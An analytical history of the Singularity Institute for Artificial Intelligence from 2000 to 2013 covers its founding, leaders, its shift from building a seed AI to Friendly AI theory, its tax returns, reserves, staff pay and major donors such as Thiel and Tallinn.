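# How the Singularity Institute survived as a small donor-funded nonprofit, 2000–2013

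## The Singularity Institute from 2000 to 2013

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American research charity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in Georgia in July 2000 to work on a single subject, the creation of machines more intelligent than people, which they and their circle called the Singularity. In January 2013 it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it still operates under that name in Berkeley, California. Before the change it had a handful of staff, and its yearly spending first came near $1 million in 2011. Few academics took its subject seriously, and no large foundation supported it. Its survival depended mostly on money and people, but also on its purpose, because its leaders changed their account of what they were trying to do.

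### Founding and legal form

Yudkowsky, who was twenty in the summer of 2000, had argued for an institute of this kind before one existed. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out a route to a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but repeatedly redesigns itself, using the intelligence it gains each time, until it passes human ability. He wanted one by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He judged nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he believed a superhuman AI had to arrive before a nanotechnological war. He proposed a nonprofit that would begin with one or two developers, because the work would go faster with people on it full time and sympathizers needed somewhere to send donations.

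Yudkowsky was confident about the engineering. In *SITE*, a May 2000 notice to a mailing list, he announced a new version of his design document *Coding a Transhuman AI* and told readers that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky, 2000).

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice began from archived web pages and tax forms, dates the Institute's incorporation to 27 July 2000. Within weeks, Yudkowsky declared large parts of his plan obsolete. He had meant to recruit volunteer programmers to an open-source project and start an industry around it. He now thought a private research team might build the seed AI with far fewer resources, and the new Institute was to house that team.

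On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001) that the Institute had become a 501(c)(3) public charity. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code covers charitable, scientific and educational organizations. Such a nonprofit generally pays no federal income tax on money it raises for its purpose, and its donors may deduct their gifts from their taxable income. It has no owners who could take a profit. Most such organizations must also file a yearly public return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, using Form 990 or a shorter version if they are small. The IRS's *Form 990* (2001) required every filer to describe what it had achieved for its exempt purpose. The IRS does not judge whether a charity's research is any good. The status is useful to historians because it produced records, including a statement of purpose that the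 Institute had to repeat or revise.

### Leaders, the move west and the new name

The Institute had no professional manager in its first years. Yudkowsky told supporters in April 2003 that it needed an executive director, and on 4 March 2004 it announced Tyler Emerson as executive director. In *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, the Institute's first bulletin, Emerson (2004) described his focus as nonprofit management, marketing and fundraising through personal relationships. His job was to gather a larger community with the resources to develop Friendly AI, a term explained below. Under Emerson, the Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 and started a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006.

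Emerson stepped down early in 2009. Michael Vassar introduced himself as president that February, the same month Yudkowsky opened the discussion site LessWrong. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director in November. According to Timelines Wiki, Vassar remained president until 2012, when he left to co-found a medical advisory company. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) thanked him as past president. Yudkowsky stayed throughout. He signed himself research fellow in 2001, Emerson's bulletin gave him the same title in 2004, and he was still speaking at the Summit in October 2012.

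The Institute changed its name for both commercial and intellectual reasons. When Singularity University, a separate organization, bought the Summit in December 2012, the Institute agreed as part of the deal to give up its name, which people could confuse with the buyer's. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January. In the leaders' market research, researchers had said they might feel awkward working for a body whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". A bland name like the Santa Fe Institute's would also leave room for the work to change. By then the Institute had also handed its training in reasoning to a new nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, which left it with research. MIRI (2013) opened a new website on 28 February and described the redesign as a sign of its recent turn away from "movement-building".

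### A subject with few academic friends

The Institute grew out of mailing lists and futurist clubs. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, had met on a mailing list for Extropians, who hoped that technology would help people overcome their biological limits. The Institute published its early technical documents on its own website, and it sponsored TransVision, the annual meeting of the World Transhumanist Association, in 2004 and 2005. Neither this history nor Yudkowsky's own background gave university departments much reason to pay attention to the Institute.

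That background could mislead even curious people. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* recalls a 2008 interview that went badly. The interviewer had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known popular writer on the Singularity. The article instead describes Yudkowsky as a stubbornly original theorist who had never attended college and wrote with "the arrogance of the autodidact".

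There were exceptions to the neglect. The Institute held its first Summit at Stanford University in May 2006, and in December 2009 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned Friendly AI and Yudkowsky in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook. The Institute's ideas were better received outside the universities. In a 2011 document, it quoted virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who had written in the *New York Times* that such ideas had "tremendous currency in Silicon Valley". The Institute had an obvious interest in choosing that quotation, but it suggests why an organization with little academic standing would settle in the Bay Area.

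Institutional funding came late. According to an early page on its website, the Institute relied solely on individual donors, and the investor Peter Thiel later became the most prominent of them. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that became a major supporter, did not make its first grant to MIRI until 2016.

### From building an AI to preventing harm from one

Accounts differ on whether the Institute originally aimed to accelerate AI or to make it safe, and the early documents partly support both. An older version of Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says that the founders set out to accelerate the development of AI and that the organization turned to managing the risks in 2005. MIRI's own history page gives much the same account but dates the change to between 2000 and 2003. Yet in its returns for 2000 to 2006, the Institute stated that its purpose was to "create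 a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which suggests a concern for safety from the first year.

The Institute used the term "Friendly AI" for a very capable AI system designed so that its goals are good for people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that would make an AI benevolent, and to work out how its psychology would differ from a human's. Researchers now call this problem "alignment", a term that entered the field more than a decade later.

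Yudkowsky's first priority was acceleration. In the plan he wrote before the founding, he wanted a seed AI to improve itself "to the level where it can decide what to do next", and he treated delay as the great danger. The word "Friendly" soon followed. In *Re*, a mailing-list reply of October 2000, he mentioned a section on Friendly AI that he had not yet published. He was discussing the idea with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who pictured a Friendly AI growing slowly inside the human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid ascent was more likely, and he hoped to persuade Goertzel that designers should prepare for one in any case. The concern with Friendly AI therefore dates from the Institute's first three months at the latest. The tax return can't show that it was present at the founding, because an organization completes its return after the year ends.

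In 2001, however, Friendliness was a property of the machine that the Institute itself intended to build. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* (2001), a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, Yudkowsky said the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the first seed AI. Persuading other AI projects to care about Friendly AI was a side activity, just beginning. As late as October 2002, Yudkowsky's *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* announced a new page called "Why Work Toward the Singularity".

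*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates the break to around late 2002, when Yudkowsky looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw how badly he had misjudged them. He concluded that a person can follow the best available argument and still be killed. One reader asked whether this had made him reconsider AI as the best route to the Singularity.

In the Institute's May 2004 bulletin, Emerson still advised people who wanted to accelerate the Singularity to accelerate AI, and people who wanted to protect its integrity to work on Friendly AI. The Institute's main project was an upcoming software effort to build the first artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle many kinds of intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky and one other person had joined the development team. A month earlier, Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* had copied from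 the Institute's website a description of a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity."

By 2004 the institute had changed the order of its work. The bulletin included a policy of starting no project with a major potential for existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity as a whole, until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. The theory of Friendliness was unfinished, so building an AI had to wait. The policy turned an engineering group with a deadline into a theory group without one, though its goal was still to build an AI.

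The purposes that the Institute stated later, as Timelines Wiki records them, moved in the same direction.

| Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| From 2007 | "Developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community for it, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
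| 2013 (as MIRI) | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", through research, public awareness and advice, and "as necessary" by building one |

The Institute moved to California in 2005, but its stated purpose stayed the same until 2007, so nothing here supports 2005 as the turning point. Practical work on general AI did not stop at once either. Goertzel became the Institute's director of research in September 2007, and in 2008 the Institute backed his OpenCog project, an attempt to write software for a general AI. OpenCog remained central to his work there until 2010. In October 2010 he published an essay against what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea". Even in December 2012, the Institute was putting most of the proceeds from the Summit sale into a fund for a "Friendly AI team".

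In 2000, the institute's founders planned to soon build a machine that would surpass human intelligence. Later summaries obscure this goal. Open Philanthropy, for example, described the founding mission as to "help humanity prepare" for such machines.

### Three senses of survival

Whether the Institute survived depends on whether "survived" means that the legal entity continued, that paid staff kept working, or that the organization still pursued its founding aim.

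The Singularity Institute clearly survived as a legal entity. The corporation founded in July 2000 has changed its name and address, but MIRI, as it is now called, counts that founding as its own and remains a 501(c)(3) nonprofit.

The Institute also kept a paid staff, though at first it could barely afford one. In May 2004 Emerson was looking for donors to match other people's gifts so that Yudkowsky could have a "subsistence salary", and he credited volunteers with the progress of the previous two months. By 2010 the Institute had a president and a chief operating officer. Yudkowsky remained on the payroll, but Emerson and Vassar both left before the end of the period.

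Whether the Institute kept its founding aim depends on how broadly that aim is stated. In January 2013, MIRI told its supporters that the mission "remains the same", namely to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. That broad claim is fair for the years after 2001, when the Institute was already writing about benevolent goals, but it is hard to defend when compared with the plan of 2000. Yudkowsky had wanted a seed AI by 2010 at the latest, and the Institute did not have one. By 2013, MIRI planned to build one only "as necessary". It has since moved further from the original plan, and now argues that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development altogether until researchers have solved the alignment problem.

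The revision is also relevant to the other two kinds of survival. When an organization promises a machine by a fixed date, its donors have a reason to leave if the date passes without one. After 2004 the Institute was asking donors to fund a theory that had to come before the machine, and nobody could say when the theory would be finished. This certainly made failure harder to detect, and it may have helped the Institute survive.

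## What the tax filings show

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page links to a tax return for every year from 2000. The returns show that the charity had about $32,000 at the end of 2004. It had enough for eight months of spending at the end of 2010 and enough for two and a half years at the end of 2013. The returns are less useful for explaining why it lasted, because total income rose every year from 2010 to 2013, the years with the fullest figures, so those accounts can't show how the Institute would have coped with a sharp fall.

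### What a charity reports on Form 990

On Form 990, a charity reports its income by type, chiefly gifts, fees for its services, investment income and gains from selling assets. It also reports its spending, with separate lines for officers' pay, other wages and professional fundraisers, and what it owned and owed on the last day of the year. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, the organization's entry in a public database run by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, gives the current limits for the shorter Form 990-EZ as $200,000 of income and $500,000 of assets.

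The tax filings leave out much that matters for a charity's survival, such as how low its bank balance fell mid-year, how much work volunteers did, and whether a large donor intends to give again. An outsider does not necessarily check the figures, either. The earliest independent accountant's review in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* is for 2012, and the earliest audit, a more thorough check, is for 2016. The older returns are the Institute's own account of itself, and at least two contain mistakes.

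According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), the organization had only recently finished switching to accrual accounting. Under that method, an organization records income when it becomes entitled to the money and costs when it incurs them. Under the simpler cash method, it records both when money changes hands, so a bill for December's work that it pays in January counts toward the later year.

A charity can continue to exist legally with no staff and hardly any money. Under current rules, one that normally receives $50,000 or less a year can file an electronic postcard instead of a return, and the IRS revokes a charity's tax exemption only after it has filed neither for three consecutive years. The accounts are more useful for judging whether the Institute could keep paying people to work.

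### Reinhart's check of the early returns

ProPublica lists figures from the Institute's tax filings starting with 2010 and offers only copies of the forms for earlier years. The most complete analysis of the returns for 2002 to 2009 is Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI* (2011), a post on LessWrong. Reinhart was considering a donation, but he had no connection with the Institute and had never given it money. He downloaded the returns from two public databases, copied the entries into a spreadsheet, and checked each year's opening and closing balances against his own calculations. He published a draft, invited corrections, and replaced it with a revised version.

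Reinhart found two errors. In one, the Institute gave its closing balance on the 2004 return as $32,445.76, although its own entries added up to $32,450.41. (Reinhart put the difference at $4.86, but his two figures are $4.65 apart.) The Institute's error was probably a slip, and its next return opened with the right sum.

The other error was larger. The Institute opened its 2006 return with $95,105, but by Reinhart's arithmetic it should have had $165,284. The gap of $70,179 is close to the $72,000 the Institute had estimated for its program work in 2005. Reinhart concluded that the Institute had left part of that spending out of its 2005 totals. He did not think any money was missing, because later returns carried on from the expected values.

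Reinhart had expected the Institute to have lost money, but he found a surplus in every year except one. His arithmetic is easy to check. His opinion that the Institute allocated its money in a "highly efficient" way deserves less weight, because he was not a neutral judge and admitted that he knew little about the finances of public organizations. He disclosed that he had pledged, before he began, to pay for someone to attend the Institute's rationality training camp, and that he had decided to give more by the time he finished.

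### The accounts year by year

Reinhart had no data for 2000 or 2001. The figures below start in 2002 and come from his commentary and ProPublica's extract. A dash marks a figure missing from both.

| Year | Form | Income | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 990-EZ | – | – | Surplus | – |
| 2003 | 990-EZ | – | – | Surplus | – |
| 2004 | 990-EZ | – | – | Surplus | $32,450 |
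| 2005 | 990 | – | – | Surplus | $95,105 or $165,284 |
| 2006 | 990 | – | – | Surplus | – |
| 2007 | 990 | – | – | Surplus | – |
| 2008 | 990-EZ | – | – | Deficit | – |
| 2009 | 990 | – | – | Surplus before a theft | about $169,600 |
| 2010 | 990 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $270,229 | $439,831 |
| 2011 | 990 | $946,356 | $955,744 | –$9,388 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | 990 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $319,847 | $752,290 |
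| 2013 | 990 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,020,290 | $1,778,189 |

The 2009 figure is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the 2010 surplus from net assets at the end of 2010. For later years, adding each year's surplus or deficit to the previous balance gives the reported net assets exactly in 2011, and to within $2,000 in 2012 and $5,609 in 2013. In 2014 the gap is $227,872. Changes in the value of investments and the switch in accounting method could each explain part of it, so comparisons between 2013 and 2014 need care.

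The Institute had only $32,450 to fall back on in 2004, which would have covered less than five months of the salary it was paying Yudkowsky by 2009. The short forms it filed for 2002 to 2004 fit an organization of that size. It used the short form again for 2008, but the limits for that form have changed over the years, so this does not mean the Institute had shrunk.

Donations rose markedly in 2006, when larger donors began giving. In 2007 three people gave about $323,000 between them, ten times the Institute's balance three years earlier. Its yearly spending doubled between 2010 and 2012, then fell by 47% in 2013.

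### Months of reserve

A common measure of a charity's financial safety is how long it could keep going if all income stopped, calculated as net assets divided by average monthly spending. Researchers who study why nonprofits close use related ratios. In 2010 the Institute spent $644,669, or $53,722 a month. Its net assets of $439,831 would have lasted 8.2 months at that rate.

A growing organization will spend its reserve faster than last year's average suggests, so it helps to repeat the second step with the following year's spending.

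| End of year | Average monthly spending | Months of reserve | Months at the next year's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $53,722 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| 2011 | $79,645 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | $109,508 | 6.9 | 12.9 |
| 2013 | $58,508 | 30.4 | 22.5 |

The Institute therefore entered 2012 with less than four months of that year's spending in hand. Reinhart had already seen in the returns up to 2009 that the balance would not have carried the organization through a year, and he advised it to save until it could. By the end of 2013 it had saved enough. Part of the improvement came from a smaller budget; at the 2012 rate of spending, the same net assets would have lasted 16 months.

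Even these figures are probably too high, because net assets include equipment, investments and anything else the organization owns, as well as cash. Some of these assets are slow to sell or may sell for less than their book value. Net assets also include money set aside for a purpose, such as the Friendly AI fund from the Summit sale, which the organization could not spend on rent without going back on its announcement.

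The Institute may also have had much less money in the autumn than its 31 December balance shows, because that balance comes just after some of its best weeks for fundraising. It often held its fundraising drives in winter. One ran from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, according to Timelines Wiki, and another was under way in December 2012.

### The asset sales of 2012 and 2013

Two unusual entries helped to build the reserve. The Institute reported gains of $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012, and MIRI reported gains of $365,806 in 2013. The sale prices may have been higher, because the filer subtracts the asset's cost and the expenses of selling it from the gross amount. Open Philanthropy's *IMM 990EZ*, the short return of a different nonprofit, shows this calculation. The full form works in the same way, and ProPublica shows a loss of $129,329 on MIRI's asset sales for 2014.

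The asset sold in 2012 was most likely the Summit, though ProPublica's extract does not name the assets. The Institute had reported no asset sales in 2010 or 2011, and Singularity University bought the conference in December 2012. The Institute had built the Summit itself and probably carried it on its books at little or no cost, so the gain would have been close to the sale price.

The 2013 entry is harder to identify. It could be a second payment from the same buyer, since the two sums are similar, or MIRI may have sold shares or other property. Its investment income rose from $481 in 2012 to $22,876 in 2013, so by then it owned something that paid a return. The full Form 990 separates securities from other assets, so it would narrow the possibilities.

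Without the asset sale, the Institute would have ended 2012 with a deficit of $12,477 ($319,847 minus $332,324), less than 1% of the year's spending. Gifts and conference income covered the other 99%. The sale made a large difference to the reserve, which would otherwise have been $419,966 at the end of the year, or 3.8 months of spending instead of 6.9.

The same subtraction for 2013 leaves a surplus of $654,484, so MIRI would have had a very good year even without the gain. Together, though, the two gains equal 39% of its net assets at the end of 2013. Most of the rest came from donations, which exceeded $1 million in both years.

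### Pay and staff

Through 2005, the Institute gave Yudkowsky grants for AI research instead of a salary. Because he was also an officer, it noted on its returns that no public funds (presumably gifts from the general public) had gone into the grants. From 2006 it reported all officers' pay as salary, and the total jumped that year along with donations.

Total officer pay then fell until 2009, although Yudkowsky's base salary rose by 20% in 2008. The 2009 return lists his pay as $95,000. When Reinhart's readers discussed the figure, Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company had paid his January 2010 salary early. If $95,000 covers thirteen months, his salary was about $88,000 a year. Vassar, the president, received $52,000.

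Whether this was low pay depends on what the staff could have earned elsewhere. One reader remarked that $52,000 was not much in New York or San Francisco, and another passed on programmers' advice to refuse anything under $90,000 in San Francisco. Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could earn a fair amount more in industry, but a third reader had seen no sign that his programming was especially good. Yudkowsky replied that he was "on the critical path for our organizational mission", and that a smaller income would leave him with less time and energy. If the staff did accept less than they could have earned elsewhere, the difference was in effect a gift to the Institute that does not appear in any tax return.

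From 2010 ProPublica gives totals for officers and for everyone else on wages.

| Year | Officers' pay | Other wages | Officers' share of spending | All pay as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $201,200 | $0 | 31% | 31% |
| 2011 | $293,547 | $27,083 | 31% | 34% |
| 2012 | $239,592 | $188,729 | 18% | 33% |
| 2013 | $221,132 | $80,257 | 31% | 43% |

The Institute reported no other wages for 2010, but it had hired a media director in 2009 and ran a program for visiting fellows, so it probably entered some of their costs under other headings, such as contractors' fees. Other wages rose sevenfold in 2012, when the Institute hired two researchers, Kaj Sotala and Alex Altair, according to MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012). The Institute paid no professional fundraisers in any of the four years.

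ProPublica's listings of individual pay begin in 2014, when Yudkowsky, the chief researcher, earned $103,120 and Muehlhauser, the executive director, earned $67,000. With benefits included, these two accounted for all officers' pay that year, and the four other directors were unpaid. Organizations rarely pay a chief researcher about 50% more than the executive director, and the gap suggests that the board thought the Institute's value lay mainly in its research.

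### Whether low fixed costs kept the Institute alive

One explanation for the Institute's survival is that it had so few fixed costs, such as rent, permanent salaries and interest on debt, that it could always shrink instead of closing. Its balance sheet gives this some support, since it owed less than $23,000 at the end of each year from 2010 to 2013, so no lender was in a position to shut it down. Its offices in 2011 were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

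Most of the Institute's spending was also fairly easy to stop. Wages took about a third of the budget from 2010 to 2012, and the rest included a yearly conference, a visiting program, travel and contracts. The reserve at the end of 2011 would have covered 5.4 months of full spending, or 16 months of wages alone. The 16-month figure is an upper limit because it leaves out rent and payroll taxes.

Yet the Institute could have kept its costs lower. Reinhart suggested that it move to a cheaper part of the world, where modest salaries would go further. One reader objected that if the researchers lived somewhere cheap while others networked in the Bay Area, the two groups would have to work together by e-mail, which is more tedious than talking in person. The Institute stayed in the Bay Area, one of the most expensive regions of the United States, near the people it hoped to recruit and persuade.

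The 2008 deficit is weak evidence that the Institute could economize under pressure. Reinhart thought the Institute was spending a surplus left over from 2007, and a charity in trouble would be unlikely to raise its best-known employee's salary by a fifth. He also observed that the Institute spent less in 2009 than in 2008, although it held a larger Summit and started the visiting program. This is better evidence that it could economize, but nothing in his account shows that a shortage of money forced it to. The theft of $118,803 did not cause the change, since the Institute discovered the loss only in November.

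The Singularity Institute recovered from that loss by raising more money. The missing money equalled 70% of what the institute had left at the end of 2009, and its 2010 surplus was more than twice the missing sum.

In 2011 donations to the Institute fell by 12%, from $756,002 to $664,211, but it increased its spending by 48%, as if its leaders expected growth. Higher income from the Summit filled most of the gap, and the Institute ended the year only $9,388 short.

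MIRI was not responding to hardship when it cut spending in 2013, although the cut looks at first like the best evidence for the theory. Spending fell by $612,006 in a single year, with wages accounting for only about a fifth of the drop, but donations rose by 32% in the same year. MIRI had stopped running the Summit, its conference, so revenue from services fell from $295,086 to $1,203. If the Summit had roughly paid for itself, ending it explains nearly half of the reduction in spending but did not improve MIRI's finances.

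The Institute also shed other costs at about the same time. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) still asked donors to help "finish launching" the Center for Applied Rationality, which was a separate nonprofit by 2013. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer and organizer of the Summit, moved to Michigan late in 2012, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). The organization could shed whole activities within a year, which would have been much harder for a charity with a building, a laboratory or long contracts. But it made these cuts by choice, while money was coming in, and by 2014 its spending was back up to $947,787.

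Low costs probably mattered most before 2005. The Institute then relied on volunteers, one researcher who lived on grants, and a director who was still looking for donors to cover the researcher's living expenses. It could not have paid several salaries in a poor year on $32,450, but it didn't have to. Staying small let it last until the larger donations of 2006, after which its survival depended much more on whether those donors kept giving.

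## Who gave the money and why

A few rich supporters, several of whom had made their money in software or the internet, paid for much of the Institute's growth after 2005. In 2007, three people gave at least two-fifths of its donations, and probably more than half. By 2011 the Institute had more donors, but it still relied on the largest ones. After 2013, MIRI came to depend on far larger gifts from a similarly small number of sources.

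### From the founders to Thiel

The Singularity Institute first asked for tax-deductible gifts in April 2001. In a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, it invited people to pay by check, credit card or PayPal. Peter Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal, later became the Singularity Institute's most prominent donor.

Ordinary supporters probably did not pay for Yudkowsky's early research, since the Institute reported that no public funds went into his grants. The money most likely came from his co-founders, because one of them, Brian Atkins, had been an internet entrepreneur.

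Thiel changed the scale of the Institute's fundraising. In February 2006 he put up $100,000 to match other donors' gifts in a campaign called the Singularity Challenge and joined the Institute's advisory board. In May 2007 he provided half of a $400,000 matching fund.

### Three gifts in 2007

In a later tax return, the Institute named its largest donors of 2007 as Thiel, who gave $125,000, Robert Zahra, who gave $123,000, and Brian Cartmell, who gave $75,000. Thiel's recorded gift is well below half of $400,000. He may have paid the rest in another year, or the campaign may have fallen short, since a matching donor owes only as much as other people give.

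Reinhart wrote in *SIAI* that these three gifts made up most of the donations in 2007, but did not give the total. He understood that 2010, when the Institute received $756,002, was its best year yet for donations. If 2007 brought in less than that, the three donors gave at least 43% of the 2007 total. If "most" means more than half, the 2007 total was below $646,000, and Thiel alone gave between 19% and 39% of it.

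Thiel and Zahra each gave more than the $101,577 the Institute reported spending on the 2007 Summit. Cartmell's gift was about the size of Yudkowsky's salary, which was probably near $73,000 before his raise in 2008. The Institute could have survived losing one of these donors by giving up a large project or a salary. If all three had left at once, it might have continued as a legal entity but would have struggled to pay its staff.

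Reinhart found a "heavy reliance on major donor support" where he had expected small gifts from futurists and LessWrong readers, and he advised the Institute to broaden its donor base. He then became a donor himself, and MIRI's donor list now shows $50,050 from him.

### Lifetime totals and gifts before 2014

That list is MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which names people and organizations that have given $5,000 or more and agreed to be named. On its own, it is a poor guide to the Institute's early years because it gives each donor's lifetime total without dates. The totals also include "matching funds leveraged", so a donor whose $5,000 gift drew another $5,000 from an employer may be listed at $10,000. If the list also credits the employer with that second $5,000, adding up the totals would count it twice.

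The list also omits important people, including Zahra, who gave $123,000 in 2007 and helped fund a matching drive in 2011, and Brian and Sabine Atkins.

The table compares donors' totals in the November 2021 and April 2026 editions of MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which helps to date some of the donations. It also includes what other records show about each donor before 2014.

| Donor | Documented support before 2014 | Total by November 2021 | Total by April 2026 |
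|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel and his foundation | Matching funds in 2006 and 2007; $125,000 in 2007 | $1,627,000 | $1,627,000 |
| Robert Zahra | $123,000 in 2007; part of a 2011 match | Not listed | Not listed |
| Brian Cartmell | $75,000 in 2007; part of a 2011 match | $146,700 | $146,700 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Part of the 2010–11 match | $1,085,447 | $1,631,447 |
| Edwin Evans | Part of two matches, 2010–11 | $564,197 | $639,196 |
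| Richard Schwall | Part of a 2011 match | $473,730 | $573,730 |
| Jed McCaleb | – | $773,137 | $773,137 |
| Loren Merritt | – | $750,000 | $750,000 |

The 2021 edition classed donors as "recent" if they had given at least $500 of their support in 2015 or later. It listed the Thiel Foundation and Cartmell as past donors, so they had given nearly all of their support by the end of 2014. Thiel's total averages about $181,000 a year if spread evenly over the nine years from 2006 to 2014.

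Thiel probably gave between 20% and 31% of all donations from 2006 to 2014. The Institute and MIRI received $4,993,243 in donations from 2010 to 2014. From 2006 to 2009, they received at least the $323,000 donated in 2007, and at most about $3 million if donations in none of those years exceeded the 2010 total. The estimate of Thiel's share assumes that the foundation's total includes all of his own gifts and no matched money from other people.

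McCaleb, a developer of the Ripple and Stellar digital currencies, and Merritt, who developed the x264 video software, count as recent donors, so their totals can't be assigned to the Institute's early period. The same problem affects Tallinn, Evans and Schwall. These five donors and Thiel had given a lifetime total of almost $5.3 million by 2021, about 40% more than all the donations the organization received from 2010 to 2013. Most histories of the early Institute that rely on the current donor list will therefore overstate the importance of some later supporters.

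The Institute eventually lost Thiel's support, but by then it could afford to. Donations to MIRI, as it was then called, rose from $1.24 million in 2014 to $1.58 million in 2015, the first year he gave little or nothing.

### How the matching drives worked

In a matching drive, large donors promise to equal other people's gifts up to a limit. If the limit is $125,000 and other people give $80,000, the large donors add $80,000 and the charity receives $160,000. If other people give $125,000 or more, the large donors pay the full $125,000.

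The Institute had a legal reason to like these drives as well as a financial one. A public charity must show that it draws enough of its support from the public, and a very large gift can make this harder. The Institute told its supporters that any one person's gifts over four years counted as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. The charity needed a public share of at least 10%, and preferably a third.

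If a charity raised $2 million in four years and one donor gave $500,000 of it, only $40,000 of that gift would count as public support, although the whole $500,000 would count toward the total. Small gifts counted in full, so a matching drive that reached its goal through small gifts brought in at least one dollar of public support for every two dollars raised, well above a third. The Institute once told supporters that it was running short of public support and that small gifts allowed it to accept more from its largest donors.

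The drives became regular events. In early 2010 the Institute sought $100,000 for its Singularity Research Challenge, and matching donors promised the same amount again. When the drive was still $11,840 short, Khan (2010), in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, passed on the Institute's final appeal to readers of the science magazine *Discover*. The Institute reached its goal, according to MIRI's news archive. Donors could fund particular research papers, but only two papers received money this way. Most of the money went into general funds, which the Institute could spend on salaries or anything else it needed.

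In the winter of 2010–11, the next drive was backed by Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile app company (MIRI, *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, 2010). At least one supporter later called the drive a success.

In July 2011 the Institute offered another $125,000, from 19 backers. MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) names Zahra, Cartmell, Evans, Luke Nosek (another PayPal co-founder), a company called Quixey, and a backer using the name Clippy. The average share was about $6,600, compared with $62,500 in the winter drive. This is good evidence that the Institute had found more people who could give several thousand dollars, although some of the 19 may have given far more than others.

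The Institute's $100,000 end-of-year campaign had reached only 20% of its goal by 28 December 2011, according to supporters discussing it at the time. The Institute offered a $115,000 match for the winter of 2012–13. Yearly donations rose by 51% in 2012 and rose again in 2013, though these totals don't show how much each drive contributed.

### Whether the drives raised new money

Some of the gifts in a matching drive would have come without it, so the new money is the total raised minus what the large donors and everyone else would have given anyway. A filled $125,000 match brings the charity $250,000. If the large donors had intended to give their $125,000 regardless and the other donors would have given $75,000 later in the year, the drive has added only $50,000.

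One supporter raised this objection during the summer drive of 2011. He asked what the backers, who were mostly regular donors, would do with their money if nobody claimed it. Unless they would keep it or spend it elsewhere, another person's gift did not cause them to give more. Another supporter replied that he had $1,100 to spare and planned to give it in proportion to how full the drive became. If it reached 80%, he would donate 80% of the money and spend the rest on a party. His employer would also match his donation. But this was only one small gift, and he said the plan was not binding.

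Gifts from ordinary donors were better evidence that the drive raised new money. One donor gave $2,000 on top of his usual yearly donation, and another added $512 to his monthly gifts. A third gave $5,100, which he said was everything in his bank account, and promised to find more before the deadline. The drive clearly prompted some people to give more that summer, but these donors chose to announce their gifts and might have given less afterward.

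The yearly totals do not settle the question. The Institute's donations fell by 12% in 2011, even though the year included a full summer drive and parts of two winter drives. If the summer drive met its target, it supplied 38% of the year's donations. The next winter drive started slowly, possibly because supporters had already given in the summer. But many donors wait until the end of December, partly because Americans must give by then to claim a deduction for that year. In MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, 71% of the money from individual donors arrived on or after 25 December.

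The drives probably raised some new money and led some donors to give sooner. Earlier gifts could be useful in themselves because the Institute's reserve was so small. The drives also gave the Institute's leaders an early sign of how much support they could expect.

### What the donors wanted

Tallinn gave the clearest reason for donating. In a statement that MIRI still publishes, he argued that machines could take over from people in steering history and that "we have only one shot at getting the transition right". He was willing to follow the Institute "across 10 time zones" because he had found no organization in his part of the world that took the problem as seriously. The Institute chose this flattering statement for a fundraising appeal, but Tallinn's later giving supports it, as his total grew by $546,000 between the 2021 and 2026 lists.

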